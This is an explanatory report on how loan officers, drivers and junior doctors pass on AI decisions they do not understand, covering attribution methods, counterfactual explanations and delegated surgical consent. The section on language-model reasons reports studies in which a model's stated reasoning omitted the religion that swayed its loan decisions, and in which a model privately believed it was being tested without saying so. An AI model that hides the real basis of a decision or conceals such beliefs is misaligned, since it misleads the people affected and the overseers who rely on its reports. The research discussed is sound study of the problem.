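# Explaining AI decisions through staff who do not understand the model

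## How an explanation reaches the person affected

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, what a scan shows and which route a shared taxi takes. The people affected usually deal with a loan officer, a doctor or a driver rather than the system itself, and they ask that person to explain the decision. Often that person did not make the decision, did not build the system and cannot see how it works. Whether the people affected receive a true explanation depends on what the system shows its staff and what the staff do with it.

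*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes a large German bank whose management handed loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. The loan consultant types in the customer's data and clicks a button marked "make a decision". Machine learning models, which rely on patterns in past data rather than written rules, then grant or refuse the loan. A refusal comes with a single page of bullet points giving reasons. In one meeting the researchers watched, the consultant looked at the screen and told the customer that his application had failed because of a problematic credit history. The customer was surprised, since he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry the customer did not know about, and the customer replied, "Mhm, okay, weird."

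Consultants at this bank often did not share the page with customers and instead gave reasons from their own experience of why loans fail. So the customer could not tell whether a reason such as "credit history" came from the model, from the page or from the consultant's memory of other refusals.

### Four stages

An explanation like this one passes through four stages. It starts with the *model*, the program that turns the applicant's data into a decision. The *explanation output* is what the system gives staff to help them explain that decision, such as a score, a chart or this bank's page of reasons. The consultant is the *intermediary*, a person who passes on a decision or its explanation but neither made the decision nor built the system that made it. The customer is the *recipient*, the person the decision affects and to whom the bank owes the explanation.

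Something different can go wrong at each stage. The model's assessment of the applicant can be wrong because its data are inaccurate or its patterns do not fit his case. The explanation output can list reasons that do not match what the model did. The intermediary can misread the output, omit parts of it or substitute other reasons. The recipient can misunderstand the answer, or accept it when there are grounds to object, like the bank customer who told his consultant "I guess you know best".

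The people who receive an explanation have trouble telling these failures apart. One consultant could not see why the system had turned down someone with an above-average income and no debts, and the only reason on the page was "unstable financial situation". He had no way to find out whether the model had found a real problem in the account data, the model had made a mistake, or the page had described the reasons badly.

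*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the model's output, regardless of how sensible the explanation sounds. The bank's page only approximated the model's reasons. This is common because many explanations are *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method computes after the decision without describing the model's full workings. One type is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output and has its own limits. A consultant who reads such a page word for word passes on any errors in it, but a more plausible explanation substituted by the consultant may be less accurate still.

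There may also be more than one intermediary. In a project on automated lending, HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found that several people usually take part at different stages. Front-desk staff meet the customer, while risk analysts have a separate role. The employee who explains the decision can therefore be someone who works less closely with the model than a colleague does.

### Who lacks which knowledge

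The complaint that staff "do not understand the AI" runs together gaps that have different causes and different remedies.

An intermediary may not know the subject of the decision. Suppose a call-centre worker has to tell a caller that an insurer's system has turned down a treatment, and the reason on the screen is "not clinically indicated". A worker without medical training can read this out but cannot say what it means for this caller, and would not notice if it were absurd.

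An experienced doctor or loan consultant knows the subject well but does not know the model. They can see that a stated reason is odd, but they cannot find out where it came from. Someone who knows the usual reasons for refusing a loan can also produce a convincing wrong one. Many intermediaries, probably including the call-centre worker, lack both kinds of knowledge.

How much it matters that staff do not understand the model depends on who makes the decision. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The six clinicians made the final decision themselves, but the five finance workers had to explain loan decisions made by automated underwriting, a role the study calls "explainer-of-record". One of them said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A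 doctor who makes the final decision has to relay only the system's contribution and can explain the rest from their own reasoning, whereas a banker has no reasons of their own to give for an automated decision. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common either position is, but they show that the two call for different explanations.

No member of staff may be able to explain a large model's output fully, because even its developer may not fully know why the model gave it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, attributes this to the fact that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. What the model learns is spread across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety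 Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, and the techniques that try to do so rest on major simplifying assumptions.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, admitted in a 2025 essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic's interpretability team studies how these models work, and for a long time its main aim was to understand their mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

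This does not apply to every system that turns down a loan. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, points out that people can follow some kinds of model quite easily, such as a short decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions). If a bank uses one of those and its front-desk staff cannot explain a decision, someone else at the bank can and could tell them how. More flexible credit models fall somewhere between these simple models and systems that no one can explain. A white paper from SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, notes that they often predict more accurately, but that it is hard to say why one applicant received a particular score. Training can teach staff only as much about a model as its developer understands.

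### What an explanation can state

Fortunately "explanation" covers several sorts of statement, and an intermediary who cannot make one of them may be well able to make another.

The simplest explanation states what part AI played in the decision. It says whether the system decided, recommended, or supplied one piece of information among many, and whether a person could overrule it. The German consultant could have said, "An AI tool made this decision and I cannot change it." That takes no technical knowledge, and he would have known it to be true. Consultants held back for other reasons. They feared looking redundant, and one said of the growing dependence on technology that "you don't want to admit that to the customer". Staff often choose not to mention the role of AI, and better explanation software would not change that.

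An explanation can also state which facts about the applicant counted most in this decision, and in which direction. The intermediary depends on the explanation output for this and, except by luck, can be no more accurate than the output is. Any such statement is selective. *Shaping Our Tools* gives the example of a model that estimates breast cancer risk from 500 inputs. Reciting all 500 would tell the patient practically nothing. A doctor explaining a diagnosis likewise gives only a few sufficient reasons. The chapter draws on a review of more than 200 social science articles, which found that people's explanations are selective. They are also contrastive, meaning that they answer why one thing happened and not another, such as why the risk is high and not medium.

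When intermediaries tell a patient which factors led a model to classify her as high risk, they can easily imply that those factors cause the risk. A model works from correlations, so if it gave weight to her postcode, it does not follow that moving house would make her healthier. An intermediary who says "you are at high risk because of where you live" suggests that it would.

Last, an explanation can describe the internal computation, the steps by which the model turned these inputs into this output. An employee could read out these steps for a short decision tree, but nobody can describe them in full for a large neural network.

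Staff can easily slip from reporting what they have seen to making claims they cannot check. Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service, uses software that changes routes during the trip, and passengers ask the drivers why. For *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026), Sohn, Kwak and colleagues interviewed 16 of the drivers, who had little training in the system's logic and little access to it. Some told passengers that the route had changed because another passenger had joined, which drivers can see for themselves. Others said that the software had set "the most efficient route overall", a claim about a calculation they had no means of checking. The drivers' tone of voice would not help a passenger tell the two kinds of statement apart.

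*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes process-based explanations from outcome-based ones. The first kind covers how an organisation designed and governs its system, and the second covers what happened in a particular case. A bank could describe its testing procedures accurately and in detail without telling a customer anything about why it turned him down. Laws differ in which explanations they require and who must give them.

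### What explanations are for

How much an intermediary needs to say depends on what the recipient wants to do with the answer. People may just want to understand what happened to them, or they may want to correct an error, contest the decision, or decide whether to agree to something. The ICO adds that they may want to change their behaviour to get a better result next time, and in the bank this may be the most pressing purpose. One finance worker whom Lee and colleagues interviewed asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" Another recalled two applicants in very similar situations, one approved and one denied, and could only offer an apology.

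The explanation a person needs depends on which of these purposes it serves. Someone who wants a human to review a decision must first know that a machine made it. Someone who wants to correct an error needs to know what data the model used and which factors affected the decision. Little of this requires details of the model's internal computation. The exception is a dispute over whether the model itself is faulty, when a lawyer or expert witness is more likely to need those details than the customer.

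An explanation that serves one purpose can get in the way of another. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested several ways of explaining algorithm-assisted credit decisions to consumers. On average, an explanation centred on the data worked best. It helped people challenge flaws in the algorithm's logic, such as its failure to use a relevant fact about them, but made them worse at noticing errors in the data about them. The researchers offer two hypotheses for this and settle on neither. Whatever the cause, an explanation needs to be judged against a specific purpose.

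How much staff can relay also depends on whom the explanation was designed for. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) argue in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that explanations should let people act on a decision and contest it, and that companies have more incentive to build such explanations for decision makers than for the people subject to the decisions. The ICO's guidance does list staff who must relay information as a separate audience. The bankers' accounts suggest that their software's designers had not thought of them that way, since a screen that reads "refer with caution" gives a loan officer very little to pass on.

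### Why consent and risk communication are useful evidence

Research on AI intermediaries is young, and much of it consists of interviews and observation in a few workplaces. Medicine has faced a similar problem for much longer. *Informed consent* is a patient's agreement to a treatment or procedure based on adequate information about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes how the doctrine became dominant during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos in which patients trusted that the "doctor knows best". The customer who told his loan consultant the same thing was showing a similar kind of trust.

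*Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, sets out five usual requirements for valid consent: the patient must receive adequate information, be capable of understanding it, actually understand it, decide without coercion or deception, and agree. An intermediary who leaves out a risk gives inadequate information, and a muddled account can prevent the patient from understanding. Making up a reason is deception, even when it is kindly meant.

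The parallel with informed consent is closest when a patient must decide on a treatment that an AI system has recommended, since nobody consents to a loan refusal. Medicine is useful for other AI decisions too, because it often has one person explain another's work. Hospitals have long let one doctor seek consent for an operation that another will perform. Similarly, in risk communication, the work of telling people how likely a harm or a benefit is, the nurse who quotes a complication rate did not run the trial it came from. In both fields people pass on knowledge they do not fully hold, and researchers have been able to compare the original information with what reached the recipient.

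The comparison makes AI decisions look easier to explain than they are, because a junior doctor who can't answer a patient's question can ask the surgeon, while the loan consultant may have nobody to ask. If the model is large enough, the bank has nobody to ask either.

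## What the model gives staff to explain with

A loan consultant with nobody to ask can still use what the system shows on screen. This may be only a score, a short list of reasons, a set of numbers attributing part of the result to each input, or a statement of what would have changed the decision. A small invented credit model can show how software produces each of these.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 0:

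s = 0.5 + 1.0 × income + 0.8 × employment length − 1.2 × overdrafts

The bank standardises the inputs, so 0 means the average for applicants and 1 means one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above it. One applicant has a slightly low income (−0.2), a short time in his job (−1.0) and more overdrafts than most (+0.5). His score is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −1.1, and the bank turns him down.

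A consultant who sees only "−1.1" knows that the applicant fell short and by how much, but not why. Requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model is not enough to fix this. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeating the model's output as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to what the applicant already knew.

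### Reasons depend on a comparison

Short employment lowered the applicant's score by 0.8 points relative to an applicant with average employment. Every feature attribution is a comparison of this kind, so the software needs a reference applicant, and somebody at the bank or its supplier has to choose one. With this formula, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference applicant's value.

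| Reference (income, employment, overdrafts) | Income | Employment length | Overdrafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (0, 0, 0) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Average approved applicant (+0.3, +0.2, −0.6) | −0.5 | −0.96 | −1.32 | −2.78 |
| Nearest application the bank would approve (+0.16, −0.71, +0.07) | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.51 | −1.1 |

Every row is correct, but staff see only one of them. Short employment leads the list if the software compares the applicant with the average applicant, and overdrafts lead if it uses the average approved applicant. Employment drops to last if the comparison is with the nearest application that the bank would have approved. An applicant who asks what to work on might therefore hear "stay in your job" at one bank and "stay out of your overdraft" at another, even though both banks use the same formula and both consultants read their screens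 correctly.

Banks turn such numbers into *reason codes*, standard phrases for the inputs that counted most against the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for credit refusals. The procedure groups related inputs into factors a customer can understand, so several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history". It then computes how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and reports the largest contributions.

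The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several possible reference points and illustrate their procedure with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input. The official commentary on the US notice rules gives two other examples, a comparison with all applicants and a comparison with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. A consultant can't tell from a phrase like "length of employment" which comparison the bank used or how close the competing figures were. In the top row of the table, they were 0.8 and 0.6.

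### Shapley values

In the loan formula, each input adds its own amount to the score, whatever the others are. In more flexible models, the effect of one input usually depends on the others. Overdrafts might count heavily only against people on low incomes, so no single figure would describe their effect on every applicant's score.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, deal with this by trying every order. Start from the reference, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far the score moves when each input's turn comes. An input's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders:

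φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Here φⱼ is the contribution of input j, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the size of the group. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do across the reference population. The last bracket is the change in score from adding j to the group, and the fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

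With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. In the loan formula, adding employment length changes the score by −0.8 every time, so the average is also −0.8. The Shapley values are therefore the top row of the table. Shapley values always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, which is −1.6 here.

When inputs interact, the averaging can keep an important reason off the list. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a higher score means a higher risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the applicant's score, but neither adds anything without the other. Past missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history is credited with all 4 points in the half of the orders where it comes after heavy credit use, and with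 none in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2. Heavy credit use also gets 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names the missed payments and the inquiries, and omits the combination that raised the score most.

Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would improve the score by 4, more than any other single correction except the credit history. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. If a model imposes a penalty for either of two faults and the applicant has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either fault.

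Attribution methods can even disagree about whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict diabetes and used two methods to explain why it gave a 30-year-old a probability of 23.5%. Shapley values indicated that the person's age raised the probability, while the method the paper proposes indicated that age lowered it. Shapley values measure how the output changes, on average, when age moves from its mean to 30, whereas the newer method measures how learning that someone is 30 should change one's guess about the output. A nurse given a chart from only one method would tell the patient that age raised the probability or that age lowered it, with no sign that another chart could show the opposite.

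### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is easier to relay. Suppose the average applicant has four overdrafts a year, with a standard deviation of four. The refused applicant, at +0.5, had six. To reach a score of 0 with everything else unchanged, he would have to get below about −0.42, which means at most two overdrafts. The consultant can tell him, "With two overdrafts instead of six, you would have got the loan."

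That is true, and it answers the question of what he could change. It would be equally true that he needed an income 1.1 standard deviations higher, or about 1.4 standard deviations more time in his job. The software picks overdrafts because they require the smallest single change in standard deviations, but that measure has little to do with how hard the change is for him to make. The statement is also not guaranteed to hold next year, when his other figures will have changed and the bank may have a new model.

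Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual *strong* if it is the nearest application that the model would approve, so any smaller change would still have meant refusal. Practical software does not guarantee this. It searches near the applicant's own application until it finds one with the opposite result, so the counterfactual is *weak*.

### When an explanation reveals anything about the model

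Staff usually generalize from the explanation of a single case. A consultant who reads "two overdrafts instead of six" will probably conclude that fewer overdrafts always help and tell the next customer so. Günther and colleagues determined when a post-hoc explanation of one decision supports any conclusion about how the model behaves in other cases.

A person may know what type of model the bank uses and what it decided, but many models of that type would have made the same decision. An explanation rules out the models that would not have produced it. It counts as *informative* if the remaining set of models is less complex than the set before the explanation. Complexity is measured by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels. A set with a model for every possible pattern of labels scores very high.

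Anyone who knows that the loan model is a weighted sum can recover the whole formula from one explanation. Dividing each contribution in the top row of the table by the applicant's value gives the weights. For employment length, the weight is −0.8 divided by −1.0, or 0.8. The constant can then be worked out from the score.

This is impossible for a decision tree of unlimited depth, because such a tree can divide applicants so finely that this applicant could have exactly these Shapley values however the tree treats any list of other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley values are uninformative about such trees but become informative once the depth has a known limit. Weak counterfactuals are also uninformative about deep trees, and about continuous functions in general. Strong counterfactuals remain informative in these cases because they give the decision for a whole region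 around the applicant.

The proofs cover a single explanation and numerical inputs. They assume that people are spread continuously over the possible values and, in most cases, that scores stay within fixed limits. They also assume that the software computes every explanation exactly, which favors the explanations because real programs only approximate them. The theory does not measure how much an informative explanation reveals, so a bank cannot use it to decide whether its own model is simple enough. A developer can help by disclosing, for example, that the model has limited depth, or by certifying that the explanation barely changes for similar applicants.

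Günther and colleagues consider the objection that a customer only wants to know about this decision, not the rest of the model. They reply that nobody can judge an explanation method one case at a time. The objection still seems to have some force for counterfactuals, because however complex the model is, it remains true that this application would have passed with two overdrafts. But by the theorem, the consultant cannot go on to draw conclusions about other applications. If the model is complex enough, nothing in the explanation excludes a refusal at one overdraft, or for a neighbour with almost the same record.

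### Faithful by which test

Suppliers may offer banks explanations that have passed a test of faithfulness, but two such tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both. The reason on the screen is "missed payment". A test of *sufficiency* keeps only the stated reason and checks whether the model still refuses. It does, so the reason passes. A test of *comprehensiveness* removes the stated reason and checks whether the refusal disappears. The same reason fails this test because the model still refuses the applicant for the court judgment.

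Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with a third test, *infidelity*, which measures how well the attributed amounts predict changes in the score. They then rewrite eight published tests in a common form, which shows that the tests differ in which altered inputs they use, what they count as a favourable response from the model, and how they combine the results.

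On their account, the problem is ambiguity rather than a failure of measurement. "Missed payment" might mean that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, or that the loan would have been approved without it. Until someone specifies which, there is no definite claim to test. The consultant usually chooses one meaning without noticing. A natural way to read the screen aloud is "Without that missed payment you would have had the loan", which is false for this applicant.

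Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the test should be chosen according to how the explanation will be used. A US refusal notice explains why the bank refused rather than approved, and it should help the applicant qualify, so they favour a reference close to the approval line. This supports using the bottom row of the table, where overdrafts rank first. They find arguments on both sides for inputs that interact and leave the question open. Their analysis covers attributions and lists of reasons, not counterfactuals.

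### What developers hand over

Even when an attribution is sound, someone, often a software developer, has to turn it into something that a nurse or a loan officer can use. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments with 194 graduate students, many of whom had already worked or interned as data scientists or software engineers. The students had to explain a cheap device that screens diabetics for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device grades an image of the eye from 0 to 4, and nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and at patients' homes. Each student spent about eight hours designing a general explanation of the product and an explanation of one result.

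In the first experiment, 124 students received a written policy that called for clear, accessible explanations. Some received a one-sentence version and others a detailed list, and the policy's stated purpose varied or was left out. The wording made almost no difference, and students often claimed to have complied when they clearly had not. In the second experiment, the other 70 students all received the detailed policy, knew that the intended readers were nurses and patients, and lost marks if they ignored the policy. They complied more, but their explanations were hardly easier to understand.

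Students used the tools they already knew. In the first experiment, 98% of the individual explanations contained an image with highlighted regions, often without explaining how to read it. One student printed the Shapley values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973". The researchers judged 88% of all solutions likely to baffle anyone without machine-learning expertise, and 22% of the patient explanations relied on unexplained medical terms. Only four individual explanations met the policy's standard of an eighth-grade reading level. The one clear improvement from the stricter marking was that more students, especially in the general explanations, described how the device fitted into a patient's care.

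The researchers made these judgements without testing the explanations on patients or nurses. The students also lacked the clinical colleagues a device company would normally have, though unlike many working developers, they had just attended lectures on explainable AI. The percentages may therefore not apply to industry, but a nurse could do little with most of these outputs, whoever produced them.

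One of the better patient explanations named the disease, described its effect on the retina and ended, "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." It included nothing about how the model reached its result. The clinical professionals Nahar and colleagues consulted wanted less detail than even the good solutions gave. They would have left out the highlighted image or replaced it with reference pictures of the disease at each stage.

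### Reasons that a language model writes

Large language models can write their reasons in ordinary sentences instead of producing charts. This also takes much less computation. Rawal and colleagues note that, by default, the popular program SHAP makes 500 extra calls to a model to compute the Shapley values for one answer, and LIME, another common attribution program, makes 5,000. A written reason comes with the answer, and staff can read it out unchanged.

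The model's written reasoning may leave out the factor that changed its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. The study created pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic, looked for pairs where the decision flipped, and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited that characteristic. In one loan pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion as a reason for either decision.

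Over 2,500 applications, that model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of similar size in hiring, mostly between 3 and 5 points. In most of the other combinations of model and characteristic, the models did cite the characteristic openly, so the written reasons are not worthless. But a loan officer who read out the debt ratio would be giving an accurate fact about the applicant that did not explain why an otherwise identical applicant of another religion got the loan.

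Some stated reasons are wrong about the application. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and say what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the thing the model had called missing. A staff member with the file open could catch that kind of error without knowing anything about the model.

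Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. One model had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi inserted a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film, but an unrelated sentence did not have this effect. Results across the study were much less clear. In one run, supplying the named fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. But only four of twelve comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and they did not include the one that Rastogi had designed the study to detect.

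Larger models do better on one measure. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Each doubling of model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the edit worked. Other difficulties remain at any size. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, and that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision. A consultant who requests the reasons again after the customer has left may get different ones.

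The most capable models of late 2026 may be harder to understand from their written reasoning than earlier models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the finding about size, because a model may become better at predicting which edit would flip its decision while writing down less of how it decided.

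### How far developers can see inside

Developers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its written reasons, though they have lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar turn at Anthropic towards near-term safety work.

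Translating internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an internal state in words and the other to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, yet the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They can also reveal traits of a user that the context implies, such as gender or occupation, which anyone reviewing a loan decision would want to know.

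Lindsey argues that as models put less of their thinking into words, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects their internal activity directly. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet cannot do this because it has no access to the model's internals. Its staff have to work with the model's answer and whatever reasons the model writes for it.

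## Delegated consent: doctors explaining operations they do not perform

In *delegated consent*, someone other than the clinician who will perform a procedure asks the patient to agree to it. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes how patients usually consent to an operation. The surgeon and the patient first discuss the possible treatments and what matters to the patient, who decides in principle to go ahead. Later, someone takes the patient through the details of the procedure, and the patient signs a consent form. Surgeons in the UK's National Health Service and in many other systems often leave this later conversation to a junior doctor, who has a medical degree but is still training.

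In principle, delegation saves surgeons' time and gives patients longer to decide. Abul Siddiky, then a junior doctor in Chesterfield, gave less flattering reasons in a 2006 letter. He wrote that many doctors see consent as a routine chore, like taking blood, that they need not do once they are more senior. He added that targets press senior surgeons to fit in as many operations as possible, so they leave juniors to talk to patients. Lloyd, Millett and colleagues reported in *Informed consent: are basic surgical trainees meeting the standards?* (2004) that doctors at a junior training grade took more than half of the consent for general surgery at one UK hospital trust.

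Hospitals can also give the job of obtaining consent to people who know much less than doctors. In Iran, one study found ward secretaries handling all consent forms. Fifteen years later, *Gaps and Gains in Informed Consent for Surgery in a Non-Western Context* found that residents, doctors training in a specialty, obtained 98.5% of the forms. The secretaries were in much the same position as the call-centre worker who reads "not clinically indicated" from a screen.

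### The conditions for delegating

*Decision making and consent*, guidance from the UK medical regulator, the General Medical Council, allows a surgeon to delegate part of the consent process. The surgeon must first consider how complex the information is, how uncertain the outcome is, whom the patient already trusts and whether anything about the patient's condition is unusual. The delegate must have suitable training and know enough about the operation, its benefits and harms, and the alternatives. They must also have the skills for a real dialogue with the patient, feel competent to hold it, and agree to ask the surgeon or another suitable colleague for any information or help they need.

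A junior doctor who does not know enough to seek consent on a colleague's behalf has a duty to say so and ask for support. The General Medical Council applies the same standards to physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who work alongside doctors but do not have medical degrees.

The surgeon stays responsible for making sure the patient has had the necessary information and time, has consented, and has realistic expectations. This goes further than the regulator's general rule in the General Medical Council's *Delegation and referral*, under which a doctor who delegates care properly is not accountable for what the colleague then does or leaves out. In Ireland, where the position is similar to the UK's, Medical Protection's *Who should take consent?* advises that the person providing the care should ideally take consent, but that a trained delegate who understands the risks may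 do it. Some courts, notably in Pennsylvania, are stricter.

In principle, then, a junior doctor never has to bluff, because they can ask someone who knows the answer, and the surgeon checks the result.

### What junior doctors report

*Valid consent in the acute hospital setting* (Zahra, Kobua and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors in their first few years of practice at a large Dublin teaching hospital. Of the 57 who gave usable answers, 55 had sought consent for a planned procedure at a senior colleague's request. None had a more senior doctor supervising the conversation, and only 10 had seen the procedure before explaining it.

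Most of the doctors still felt they knew enough. Among the 54 who answered the questions about knowledge, 91% felt able to explain the benefits, 87% the risks and 67% the alternatives, including no procedure at all, while 63% felt able to answer any question the patient might ask. Seventy percent gave the patient nothing in writing, perhaps because there was often nothing to give. Thirty-two of the doctors said that no leaflet or fact sheet existed for the procedure. The survey did not check whether doctors who felt able to explain the risks could list them.

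The surveyed doctors also said what they would do if they did not know a procedure well enough. They could choose more than one answer and gave 64 in all. Of these, 19 were to tell their supervisor that they were not comfortable, 13 were to ask a senior colleague to help with the conversation, 29 were to look the procedure up and carry on, and three were to carry on and hope that the patient did not ask anything difficult. Only half of the answers involved a senior colleague, even though doctors have some reason to say in a survey that they would ask for help. When they wanted more information, they chose "any online resource" more often than a senior colleague (41 answers to 25).

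Other surveys suggest that junior doctors often ask for consent even when they know they don't understand the procedure well enough. *Informed Consent: Exploring Surgical Residents' Beliefs, Attitudes and Practices* (Bean, Magwood and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 38 surgical residents at a Canadian teaching hospital and found that 82% had asked a patient for consent while believing that they knew too little about the risks. They felt under pressure to get it done, and it distressed them. In the United States, *Piloting a Nationwide Survey of General Surgery Residents* (Angle, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of first-year residents took consent for unfamiliar procedures about half the time. Only 1.4% of the residents the survey tried to reach replied, so the national figure may be very different.

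*Confidence level, challenges, and obstacles faced by orthopedic residents* (Alomar, 2021) had a much better response, with 313 residents from 44 training centres in Saudi Arabia. Residents reported which of seven elements of consent they routinely covered: the disease, the operation and who performs it, its benefits, its risks, the alternatives, what happens without surgery, and answers to all the patient's questions. Only 4.2% said they covered all seven, and the largest group, 37%, said they covered three. Nearly everyone discussed risks and benefits, but most left out the alternatives and the likely course of the disease without surgery. A patient told only about the operation can understand it well and still not realise there is a choice.

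Yet 77% of the same residents called their confidence good or adequate. When Alomar asked about each element separately, only 34% were confident about all seven. This gap is a problem for a rule that relies partly on whether the delegate feels competent. Another common difficulty was putting medical terms into Arabic, the first language of the residents and their patients. Alomar suggests this was probably because the residents had learned medicine in English, so they could know what a term meant but have no ordinary words for it. Staff who have to explain a phrase displayed by software may have the same difficulty.

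### What tests and recordings add

A few studies have tested doctors' knowledge rather than relying on what doctors say about themselves. *A study on surgical knowledge of house officers* (Arumugam, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2003) tested first-year doctors in Swansea on ten operations. Senior surgeons listed the points that a patient should hear about each operation. For a hernia repair there were 11, including the use of mesh, the risk of recurrence, and when the patient could drive or lift weights. Five of the doctors were finishing a six-month surgical post and five had just graduated. The new graduates then received leaflets on the operations and took the test again a month later. The table gives the median scores for five of the ten operations, as a percentage of the points on the surgeons' list.

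| Operation | Finishing the post | New graduates | New graduates after leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid removal | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Hernia repair | 55% | 45% | 82% |
| Keyhole gallbladder removal | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Mastectomy | 36% | 36% | 73% |
| Keyhole repair of rectal prolapse | 14% | 0% | 71% |

On four of the ten operations, doctors at the end of the post scored no better than those who had just started. Each group had only five people, so the exact scores mean little, and the new graduates may have improved partly because they had seen the questions before. But a rise from 0% to 71% is hard to explain that way. The new graduates learned more about what to tell patients from a set of leaflets than the other doctors had learned from six months on a surgical ward.

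Doctors may know the points they should cover and still not tell the patient. *Do Interns Learn On-The-Job How to Obtain Proper Informed Consent* (2024) scored simulated consent conversations, which are closer to what patients hear. Eighteen surgical residents in Buffalo, New York, sought consent from an actor playing a patient who needed the right side of the colon removed. The second-year residents had typically taken consent more than 50 times, and the first-years between 6 and 15 times. The second-years averaged 11.4 out of 20 for the conversation, and the first-years 11.2. A study this small could miss a modest benefit from experience, but not a large one.

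All 18 doctors mentioned bleeding and infection. Fewer mentioned the risks specific to this operation, such as a leak where the surgeon rejoins the bowel. Bleeding and infection are risks of almost any surgery, so a doctor can warn of them without knowing anything about the particular operation. The German loan consultants did something similar when they gave customers the usual reasons for refusing a loan.

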